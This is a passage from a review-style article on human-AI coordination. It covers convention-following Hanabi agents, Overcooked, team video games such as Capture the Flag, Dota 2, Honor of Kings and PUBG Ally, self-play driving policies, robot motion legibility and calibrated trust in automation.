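| Astra, written conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid with Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| Hybrid with Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

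OBL plays well with the human-trained bots and very badly with the Will-Hanabi bot, although both follow H-Group conventions. The bots probably differ in how they handle a partner that breaks those conventions. The human-trained bots learned from players who mix techniques freely, and their networks take the partner's earlier moves into account. A bot with a fixed set of conventions may keep interpreting OBL's hints by conventions that OBL doesn't follow. An agent's score with one "human-like" partner can therefore be a poor predictor of its score with another.

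The written conventions raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together. The conventions didn't clearly help with the human-trained bots. Experienced H-Group players use more than the first level of conventions, so a program that knows only that level may misread their more advanced moves.

Weaker models couldn't turn the written conventions into a working program. With the conventions, the average self-play score of programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 13.82 to 1.54. The average for Claude Sonnet 5's programs fell from 16.80 to 11.47, although they did better when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot.

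### Pulling a neural network towards the program

Even the best programs score about two points less with their own copies than OBL does. Chirra's team suspect that a hand-written procedure for tracking what each player knows over a long game is hard to get right, whereas a neural network can learn this from billions of steps of self-play. A network has no direct way of learning from a written page, however, so they use the program as its tutor. The hybrid's training minimises

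$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$ is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the score rises. In the second term, $\tau$ is everything the player has seen so far, $a_{\text{code}}$ is the move the program would make, and $\pi_\theta$ is the network's policy. With the team's setting of $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.14 if the network assigns the program's move a probability of 50%, and 0.92 if the probability is 1%.

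Self-play can settle on any convention that scores well, so even a weak bias toward one can determine which the network learns. The network can still depart from the program's choice when another move earns clearly more. Both hybrids score as well as OBL when paired with copies of themselves, and better than OBL when paired with either kind of bot. They also score higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with itself.

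The written conventions also led agents to use the finesse, a move that agents trained by ordinary self-play almost never attempted. In the three-player version, Alice hints at Cathy's red 2 while the red stack is empty, and Bob concludes that his newest card must be the red 1 and plays it. Chances to do this arose on about 0.4% of turns. Astra's programs never completed a finesse unaided, but they completed 32% of these chances with the written conventions. Two hybrids completed 45% and 55%, and the Will-Hanabi bot completed 48%.

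### Forming a convention during the game

The coding agents did well on OvercookedV2 without written conventions or a new algorithm. Gessler and colleagues had concluded that the game needed new algorithms able to adapt during play. In the table, the last four columns show scores for policies paired from separate runs of the same method. Negative scores come from penalties for wrong deliveries and for pressing the recipe button.

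| Kitchen | Self-play RL, own copy | Self-play RL | Best earlier method | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 | 191 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 203 | 211 |
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 | 137 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 130 | 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 172 | 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 218 | 177 |

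In the Demo Cook kitchens, the cook who sees the recipe can start the dish, and the other cook can look at what is in the pot. In the Grounded kitchens, the programs take a 5-point penalty for using the recipe button, so they score less than self-play agents that share a private code.

In the Test-time kitchens, which have no button, the programs work out a code as they play. In one of Astra's programs, the cook who knows the recipe places a marker and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. If the ingredient is right, the program reuses that marker. If nothing happens, it tries another. The part of the program that controls the other cook also learns. If the marker changes after cooking has begun, it treats the change as a correction and can set the wrong dish aside. The two cooks can adjust to each other during the game, which wouldn't be possible with a fixed code.

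### Capable models told to maximise self-play

The instructions mattered as much as the model. Chirra's team repeated the OvercookedV2 experiment with the same tools and time but asked the agents only to maximise their self-play score. More capable models scored higher with their own copies but lost more points when paired with programs from separate runs. They were better at finding specialised codes that only a copy could read, which the self-play score rewards, as in the lever game. When asked to cooperate with independent partners, more capable models did better with those partners too.

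### Why earlier language models failed

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in the same month in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. They tested language models on nine small games, each built around one coordination problem. One was the cat-and-dog game from the OBL paper, where Alice can signal with a light without losing reward, or give up reward to remove a barrier.

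Removing the barrier is the safe choice between strangers. But in one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and still chose "light on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "light on" naturally meant the dog. GPT-5.2 normally removed the barrier about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was.

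Models that wrote programs did no better. Some paired the words in order and matched "cat" with "light on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "light off". Even a shared rule such as alphabetical order can fail if the players read the game in different languages, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The two studies share several authors but differ in both models and procedure. Hayler and colleagues mainly used older models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and had them write each program in a single pass. Chirra's team used newer models that could test and revise their work. To separate the two explanations, they also had three newer models write programs in one pass. These are the average Hanabi scores for pairs from separate runs:

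| Model | One pass | After testing and revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.98 | 13.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.66 | 18.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.91 | 19.43 |

The model and revision both contribute, though the model makes the larger difference here. Programs that Astra wrote in one pass beat the strongest earlier RL method in nine of ten game settings. Revised programs did better than one-pass programs in 25 of 30 comparisons across models and settings.

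A newer model isn't always a better partner, however. Hayler's team found that when GPT-5.6 Sol chose its moves directly, it removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2 had. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always removed it. Yet Sol's revised programs for the Grounded kitchens, where the choice is similar, averaged 129 and 133 points across separate runs. The same model can apparently fail at a coordination problem when it answers at once but solve a similar one when it can test its ideas.

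Advice in the prompt also helped. When Hayler's team told the models to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, the models consistently removed the barrier. But in games where players had to form a convention as they went along, the same advice made the models too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option.

### What the models already knew

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about games, and independent runs of one model share the same training data. Good results could therefore reflect memorization of the benchmark as well as skill at coordination.

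Chirra's team questioned the models to find out. Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, while Fable and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, and no model could reproduce a layout exactly. Results in two newly designed kitchens are better evidence, because a model could have learned from reading about the original kitchens even if it can't recall their names. In the new kitchens, Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points across separate runs, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play RL.

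Prior knowledge almost certainly helped the models in Hanabi. When asked to recall the H-Group's first-level conventions, they earned 83% to 89% of the points, although they got only 42% to 75% of the worked examples right. This knowledge probably explains much of why Fable, without the written text, scored nearly three times as much with the Will-Hanabi bot as OBL did. It also makes the unaided runs a poor test of coordination from the rules alone. But knowing what people commonly do is an advantage for an agent meant to play with them, and human strangers rely on such knowledge too.

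### From bots to people

Chirra's team tested their programs and hybrids only with other programs and bots. They warn that the results aren't evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world. A person may tire, forget a hint or change their mind about what the partner means. The scores also don't measure whether people would trust these agents or enjoy playing with them.

Both kinds of Hanabi bot also follow the H-Group's system, so good scores with them are weak evidence of how well an agent would play with casual players. In the 2022 trial, human experts averaged 23 points with one another but only 9 with beginners, who did much better with agents trained on a broad mix of games. A hybrid that expects everyone to know the H-Group's conventions could also score poorly with beginners.

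Written conventions are easier to replace than a collection of games, so a group with its own conventions could describe them on a page and have a coding agent write a partner that follows them. A trial with newly invented conventions would show how much the models depend on having read about the H-Group's conventions during training.

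## Team video games: learned teammates among ordinary players

In Hanabi and Overcooked, a person usually has one partner and no opponents. Most commercial team games are faster, and many have larger teams that fight each other. People have played such games alongside learned agents since at least 2018. Many liked the agents, but players gave low ratings to teammates that ignored their signals.

### Capture the Flag

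In Capture the Flag, each team has a flag at its base. A player scores by carrying the other team's flag home while their own team's flag is still there. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base and makes them drop the flag if they are carrying it. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained agents to play a version of this game in teams of two.

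The Capture the Flag researchers trained 30 agents at once. For each game, the program drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from this group and generated a new map, so an agent couldn't rely on one partner's habits or one map's layout. Researchers working on Overcooked later varied partners and kitchens for the same reason. Games lasted five minutes, so wins and losses came too rarely to learn from, and each agent also had its own point values for events such as picking up a flag. An agent that fell well behind another copied the stronger agent's policy and point values, sometimes with small random changes.

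The researchers then ran five tournaments with eight people each. All 40 had played first-person games before. Each person played seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, some human and some agents. The researchers didn't tell the players which were which or allow them to talk to each other. Teams of two agents captured 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. Teams of one person and one agent had a 5% chance of beating two agents, and teams of two people never did.

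In a study of *Capture the Flag* by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. Most of the teammates people preferred were machines, according to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*. Nobody knew which players were machines, so these opinions can't reflect a prejudice for or against AI.

The ratings may partly reflect skill, however. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and fired at a newly visible opponent about twice as fast. Players have good reason to rate a teammate highly if it often captures flags, even if it cooperates poorly. The agents were also compared with human teammates who couldn't speak, and people usually cooperate better when they can.

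Another test suggests how much talking can help. Two professional games testers, who could talk freely, played as a team against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on one unchanging map, they were winning consistently. They had drawn the agents' usual routes and told each other how to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. Fixed routes made the agents easier to beat but might also make an agent easier to work with.

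### Playing alongside OpenAI Five

Dota 2 has two teams of five, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019, learned the game with copies of itself controlling every hero. This training should have made it a poor partner for people, according to the reasoning of Carroll's team.

OpenAI also tried its Dota 2 agents in mixed teams with humans, without extra training, and was surprised by how well this worked. Its testers reported that they felt supported, learned from the agents and generally had fun. Sheever, a Dota 2 commentator, said an AI teammate's hero had died trying to help her after she made a poor decision: "he believed in me. I don't get that a lot with [human] teammates."

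A simpler explanation is that the agent had only ever played with copies of itself, so it acted as if Sheever's move was a good one. The 2019 Overcooked study described the same behavior. The team lost a hero as a result, but Sheever enjoyed it.

For four days that month, anyone could sign up to play with or against OpenAI Five. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports 42,729 matches in total. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot* reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, which leaves roughly 35,000 cooperative games. That is far more games than in any of the Hanabi or Overcooked trials, but both articles mainly report how rarely people beat the agents.

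The comments OpenAI published were made before this event, and a company announcing a success is likely to choose favourable ones. Siu's team mentions Dota 2 players who were less happy with OpenAI Five. Neither set of comments shows how many players felt the same way.

### Why these games are more forgiving than Hanabi

A Hanabi player needs their partner's hints and must interpret them correctly, whereas a Capture the Flag player can see where they are going and can carry a flag home alone. A teammate's unexpected route may be puzzling, but it doesn't stop anyone else from playing. On a team of five, each player also depends less on any one teammate.

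A teammate's skill is easier to see in games with opponents. Players in Dota 2 can see a strong agent win fights, and they benefit even if they don't know why it went where it did. In Hanabi, which has no opponents, a strong agent can't show its skill if its partner misreads its hints.

Most team video games also let players talk or mark places on a map, so a person can ask for help directly, which Hanabi's rules forbid. But communication can't explain the good ratings in Capture the Flag, because the researchers didn't allow it. Being able to communicate may even raise people's expectations, because a player who has asked for help will notice when nobody comes.

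### Commands in Honor of Kings

Gao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Honor of Kings*, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2 (*Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, 2023). They work for Tencent, the game's parent company. They started with Wukong, a self-play agent that can beat top players. Wukong couldn't use the signals that people send by dragging a symbol onto a small map, and people often couldn't tell what it was planning.

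The new agents exchange commands with people. Each command consists of a place (one of 144 squares on the map), something to do there, such as attacking a dragon, and a time limit of 20 seconds. People complete about 80% of such plans within that time. The program turns a player's signals into commands, and shows the agents' commands to the player as signals. Three neural networks handle the work:

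1. **Proposing a command.** The first network learned from recorded games by the top 1% of players. It predicts where such a player would be in 20 seconds and what they would be doing, so the agents propose plans that people are likely to recognise.
2. **Carrying it out.** The second network is a version of Wukong with an extra reward for approaching the commanded place. If the agent is at distance $d_t$ from the place at one step and $d_{t+1}$ at the next, the extra reward is proportional to $d_t - d_{t+1}$.
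3. **Choosing among commands.** The third network estimates how valuable each available command would be, including the agent's own, and picks the best. An agent can therefore turn down a person's command. If it accepts, it goes to the place but decides for itself what to do there.

The weight on the extra reward determines how obedient the agent is. With a large enough weight, it completed nearly every command but won far less often, partly because it died following bad commands. The researchers chose a weight at which it completed 82% of commands and still played about as well as the original agent.

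### Silent, random and selective teammates

Thirty experienced players took part, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing which of three types they were. "Silent" agents followed their own plans and didn't communicate. "Random" agents picked a command at random, and "selective" agents used the full system. The opponents were always five silent agents. The researchers slowed all the agents' reactions to about a third of a second to bring them closer to those of strong human players.

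After each match, participants rated their teammates from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect").

| Teammates | Players | Win rate | Response to commands | Overall rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | Top 30% | 23% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Silent | Top 1% | 42% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Random | Top 30% | 5% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Random | Top 1% | 28% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Selective | Top 30% | 37% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Selective | Top 1% | 54% | 4.1 | 4.5 |

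The Hanabi complaint about ignored hints recurs with the silent agents. They were excellent players, but participants rated their responses close to "poor".

The selective agents followed 73% of the commands from top players and 61% of those from other players. People followed 73% to 79% of the selective agents' commands, about the same share as they follow from each other, but only 36% to 41% of the random agents' commands. The top players rated the selective agents slightly higher than the other players did, unlike the Hanabi experts of 2021.

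If the matches were split evenly, each win rate comes from about 100 matches, so the 12-point gain for top players could be due to chance. But the selective agents also did better when more people were on the team, winning 39% of matches with two people and 18% with three, compared with 26% and 8% for the silent agents. Win rates fell as people replaced agents, which also shows how much strong teammates help in this game.

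Participants rated the random agents slightly higher than the silent ones for responding to commands, but much lower overall. Gao's team conclude that collaboration matters less than winning. But participants had a financial reason to care about winning, since they earned $5 per match and another $2 for a victory.

Winning probably doesn't fully explain the ratings. Top players won 28% of their matches with random agents and rated them 1.2, while the weaker group won only 23% with silent agents and rated them 2.7. The comparison is rough because the two groups may expect to win at different rates. But the random agents may have annoyed players more than the silent ones did because they kept sending commands, which participants found mostly unreasonable (1.7 to 1.9).

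### Rewarding an agent for helping

The selective agents still played only to win. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. The most popular goal, ahead of winning, was a high MVP ("most valuable player") score, which rates a player's own performance. Players also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more highlight moments and collect more resources.

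Developers can train an agent to help a person by adding rewards for the person's goals to the agent's own. In simulation, an agent trained this way followed the human model around for the whole match, and its team won far less often. The person achieves some of these goals without help, and the agent is rewarded for those too.

The 2024 method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, subtracts what the person would have achieved anyway. First, the original agent plays with a human proxy, and a network learns $V_0(s)$, the reward that the proxy can expect from situation $s$ onwards. The gain from an agent's action $a$ is then

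$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_H \mid s, a\right] - V_0(s)$$

where $G_H$ is the total reward for the person's goals from that point on.

Suppose a player is heading for a monster worth 4 points, but half the time the original agent takes it first. $V_0$ is then 2. If the agent leaves the monster alone, so that the player is sure to get it, the gain is 2. If the player would have got it anyway, $V_0$ is already 4, so the agent gains nothing by standing nearby.

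The agent then continues its training. It learns to favour actions for which the following sum is high:

$$A(s,a) + \alpha\left[\Delta(s,a) - \bar{\Delta}(s)\right]$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is how much better the action is than usual for the agent's original rewards, and $\bar{\Delta}(s)$ is the average gain from actions that help the person. Actions with no positive gain don't count as help. The researchers set $\alpha$, the weight on helping, to 2. In half of the training matches, the agent plays only with other agents, which keeps it from forgetting how to win.

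### More enjoyable, with slightly fewer wins

Another test with 30 players, again half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, compared the new agent with the original Wukong. Each person played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing which type they had.

| | Top 1%, original | Top 1%, new | Top 30%, original | Top 30%, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
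| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

The weaker group did better on all four personal goals with the new agent than the top players did with the original. Participants also rated the new agent higher overall and for sensible behaviour, help with their goals and gaming experience. One top player said it "helps me do what I want to do, and this feeling is amazing."

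Training rewarded the agent for these four goals, so the improvement in them is unsurprising. The ratings are more informative, because players preferred the new agent even though they won no more often with it. In the 2023 study, players may have liked the selective agents because they won more with them. The result also fits the target-chasing game described earlier, in which people preferred an agent that left their targets alone.

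The effect of helping on the win rate is uncertain. If participants split their matches evenly between the agents, each win rate comes from 150 matches, and drops of 4 or 5 points could easily be chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 matches per agent, so helping probably does lower it a little. Gao's team can limit the drop by having the agent help only when it estimates that its side is doing well, and otherwise play to win.

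Each match had only one person for the agent to help. In a team with several people who all want the highest score, the agent would have to decide whose highlights to support, and the others might find it a worse teammate than an agent that just played to win.

### How PUBG Ally divides the work

*PUBG: Battlegrounds* is a shooting game in which players land on an island, search for weapons and try to be the last ones alive. In June 2026, its publisher, Krafton, opened a two-week public test of PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that talks with the player. GamesBeat's *Krafton launches beta for AI ally in new PUBG arcade mode* reports that one person plays in a team of two with an AI character called Ella.

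NVIDIA, which supplies some of Ally's models, published an interview with Krafton's developers about how Ally works. If a player asks for a particular rifle, for example, speech recognition turns the request into text. A small language model with 2 billion parameters retrieves a written description of what is nearby, then generates a reply and selects an action for Ally. It passes the action to a behaviour tree, a structured set of rules that controls the character. The tree makes Ally walk over and pick up the rifle. If an enemy appears on the way, the tree makes Ally react without waiting for the language model.

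Everything runs on the player's own computer, because the developers found that language models on remote servers often responded too slowly. The language model learned how to talk about the game and when to check facts about the match from a larger model's examples.

Ally therefore differs from the agents in Capture the Flag and *Honor of Kings*, which learned to move and fight by RL, so people's opinions of it are better evidence about talking teammates than about RL. Its vocabulary covers much more than places on a map, but the developers kept the task manageable by limiting Ally to one map, one mode and a fixed list of items.

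### Player tests and publicity

Before the public test, Krafton rented internet cafes and had over 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ally, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. The team first scored each version with a weighted sum of measurements of its dialogue and actions. The testers ranked the versions very differently from these scores, so the team repeatedly adjusted the weights to match what players valued.

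This is the most useful result Krafton has reported, although the company gave no figures for the size of the mismatch. As in Hanabi, people's ratings were hard to predict from measured traits, even though the developers had far more matches than the academic studies.

The player comments in NVIDIA's interview are mostly about Ally's memory. One person asked Ally to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and in later matches Ally found one without being asked again. Another told Ally their name once and heard it use the name in the next match. The developers chose these examples, so they show what some players liked but not how many liked Ally.

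Krafton's head of game AI research told Korean reporters in July that players dislike AI bots that play too well (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표*). He said the aim was a human-like character that people would want as a partner, rather than one that beats them. If his remark applies to teammates as well as opponents, it is hard to reconcile with Capture the Flag, where participants liked partners who were much more skilled than they were. The difference may partly be because those participants didn't know which teammates were machines.

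Other public statements are weaker evidence. Before the test, Krafton promised a teammate that would continuously adjust its strategy, but this describes the design, not how players experienced it. On the day the test opened, Allan (2026), in *'I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce'*, reported that many players were sceptical, but these were first reactions to the news. The abstract of a November talk by Krafton's research lead, AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), advertises lessons from the live test but gives no results.

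Krafton could test the effect of conversation by giving some players the same behaviour tree without the language model, much as Gao's team compared selective agents with silent ones. If the talking version got better ratings at a similar win rate, conversation would be the likely reason.

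## From games to driving and robots: what safe coordination requires

When people misread their partners in these games, they lost nothing worse than points. Applying the results to the safety of cars and robots takes an argument with four steps:

1. A system can score well with its training partners and still do badly with people.
2. People may be unable to predict what such a system will do.
3. People who can't predict a partner misjudge when to rely on it.
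4. Where errors injure people, that misjudgement is a hazard.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued more broadly that researchers should study cooperation as a problem in its own right. They said it depends on understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they can believe, and having institutions such as shared rules. Driving involves all of these. A driver at a junction guesses what the others will do, signals a turn, edges forward to show that she is going, and counts on everyone knowing who has priority.

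### Self-play drivers among recorded traffic

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated drivers on 200 nine-second scenes of real traffic. Each car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. Some policies learned through self-play alone. Others also received a small penalty for deviating from a model of human driving, an approach similar to that of the human-regularised Hanabi agent. That model was trained on just 30 minutes of recorded driving.

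The researchers then tested each policy in two ways. In one test, the policy controlled every car in the scene. In the other, it controlled one randomly chosen car while the rest replayed the movements of human drivers. The table gives collision rates.

| Training | Scenes | With its own copies | Among recorded drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | Used in training | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| Human-regularised | Used in training | 3.0% | 10.1% |
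| Self-play | New | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Human-regularised | New | 6.4% | 14.7% |

The roads and destinations are the same in both tests, so most of the rise comes from the change of partners. The average also understates how badly self-play did when cars had to deal with each other, because more than 70% of the recorded routes never crossed another car's route. Where routes did cross, the self-play cars collided 40% to 65% of the time.

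Recorded drivers can't react to other cars. A real driver would often brake for a car that pulled out in front of her, so the test probably exaggerates the number of crashes. It also can't be used to detect problems that begin with a reaction, such as two drivers who both stop and then both start again. Cornelisse and Vinitsky accept that only driving on real roads can truly measure compatibility with people.

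### More simulation, and a little human data

Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, using 20 billion training steps instead of 140 million and adding a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The table shows how the policies performed among recorded drivers in 10,000 new scenes.

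| Human driving used | All collisions | Collisions the policy caused | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

With half an hour of human driving data, the policy caused two thirds fewer collisions. But more cars went off the road, so the share of successful trips hardly changed.

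Between the two studies, the collision rate for plain self-play fell from 27.3% to 2.7%, a far larger improvement than human data produced within the second study. Much of what looked like a clash with human driving in 2024 therefore disappeared without any human data. The most likely reasons are more training and the explicit penalty, though other details of the set-up also changed.

The human data also changed how the cars drove. They kept longer gaps, gave way at junctions, and took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene instead of 3.8. The worst impact changed a car's speed by 7.4 metres per second, compared with 14.8 for plain self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the share of collisions above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, but the 23.3% doesn't fit their other results. If 23.3% of collisions were above 15 mph and 61.6% were above 5 mph, the average impact would have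 to be at least 2.4 metres per second, but they report 2.1.

In the 200 hardest scenes, even the policies with human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

### Strong driving without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used no human driving data. They trained a single network to control every road user in a simulator called Gigaflow, over 1.6 billion km of driving. The network beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged that only five were both avoidable and caused by the network.

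Training without human data can still include human conventions, so this may only seem to contradict the 2019 Overcooked result. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues rewarded cars for keeping to the middle of the lane and driving in its official direction, and penalised them for crossing red lights and accelerating harshly. Gigaflow's rewards therefore specify which way cars should travel, which Overcooked's rewards don't do for cooks. Cornelisse and colleagues object that Gigaflow used nine hand-tuned reward terms, an approach they consider laborious and brittle.

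The training partners also varied, as they do in fictitious co-play. Each car had its own random weights on the rewards, so some were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No car could observe another's weights. Up to 5% of the cars sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard for no reason. The stated aim was a driver that stays safe without anyone else's cooperation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out a related advantage: self-play produces many dangerous encounters that are extremely rare in recordings of human drivers.

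Traffic also makes it somewhat easier for drivers to be compatible. Lanes keep most cars apart, drivers can see each other move, and nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash. A car can keep its distance from a slowing vehicle without working out why that vehicle is slowing, whereas a Hanabi player who doesn't know why a partner gave a hint has no similarly safe response.

No person drove in any of the tests of Gigaflow's policy, so how well it would do among people is still unknown. The other cars on the benchmarks mostly followed programmed rules, such as a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap ahead, and don't misread other drivers as people can. The policy went over 3 million km between incidents in a simulation where it controlled all the traffic. The team mention for reference that US drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, but those drivers share the road with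 people who drive differently from them.

### Who gives way

A smaller attempt to repeat Gigaflow's success shows that a perfect record among copies of the same policy can hide weaknesses. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and did much worse on the benchmarks.

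The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The cars would have crashed if both had kept a constant speed. The same policy drove both cars, and there were no collisions. But in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the policy changed which car gave way in only one of the 63 encounters.

The copies had evidently learned a way to decide who goes first that differed from the legal rule. The reward didn't favour giving way at these lines. A human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait, and may not brake in time if it pulls out. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In a separate benchmark with rule-driven traffic, two of the 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because the policy didn't yield at a four-way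 stop. The policy also sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, after which both braked and neither moved again. The agents in the Coordination Ring kitchen had a similar problem when they met a person head-on.

The policy's treatment of pedestrians would also be hard to interpret. When a simulated pedestrian used a crosswalk, the car stopped 14% of the time, passed behind them 71% of the time, and cut in front 15% of the time. Passing behind avoids a collision, but the pedestrian can't be sure until late that the car won't hit them.

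### Motion that people can read

The driving studies support the claim that an agent's good scores with copies of itself don't carry over to other partners, but none tested whether people could predict what a car would do next. *SPACeR* (2025), which anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably. That concern is reasonable, but the paper did not measure predictability.

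*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) models predictability and legibility mathematically, assuming that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Under these models, the most predictable path can differ from the most legible one, and experiments with observers confirmed this.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a standard way to score legibility:

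$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

Here $\xi$ is the robot's path, $T$ is its duration, and $P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})$ is the probability an observer assigns to the true goal after watching up to time $t$. The weight $f(t)$ is larger early on because early clues are more useful.

Suppose a robot arm takes one second to reach for one of two neighbouring cups, and the weight falls steadily from 1 to 0. If the arm moves straight and the observer can only guess until 0.8 seconds, the score is 0.52. If the arm curves away from the wrong cup and the observer is certain after 0.2 seconds, the score is 0.82.

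Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its intent clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a path could depart from the expected one. Legibility improved significantly within that limit in tests with novice users, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot was about to do.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot's motion and fallback behaviour become more predictable as uncertainty grows, and that the robot yield or ask for clarification if its motion can't make its goal clear. This would rule out a robot deciding priority by its own rule, as the Tartu policy does.

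### When to rely on a machine

The link between prediction and reliance comes from automation research that predates these agents. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call misuse, where people rely on a system when they shouldn't. Too little leads to disuse, where people ignore or switch off a system that would have helped.

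Getting the overall level of trust right isn't enough. Suppose a system handles 80 out of 100 situations correctly and fails in the other 20.

| When the person relies on it | Relied, but it failed | Didn't rely, but it would have worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 20 | 0 |
| In 80 situations picked at random | 16 | 16 |
| Never | 0 | 80 |
| After recognising most failures in advance | 2 | 4 |

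A person who relies on a system 80% of the time because it succeeds 80% of the time will still make 32 errors in 100 decisions if she can't tell when it will fail. To do well, she has to be able to predict its failures. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust follows such differences in capability. Predictability therefore matters for safety even when a system's average performance is publicly known.

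Both kinds of error appear in the Hanabi experiments. People kept assuming the Outer agent's hints had a meaning they often lacked. Some people stopped cooperating with the Other-Play agent, although a few of the highest-scoring teams included it.

Misplaced reliance has also caused real accidents. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in 1995 after its navigation system lost its satellite signal and the crew kept trusting the position it displayed. This is good evidence of the hazard, but the system wasn't a learned one, and the crew overlooked a fault rather than misreading strange behaviour. The studies of self-play driving don't show how people rely on learned systems either, because they involved no people who could rely on the cars.

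### Three controllers in a multitasking test

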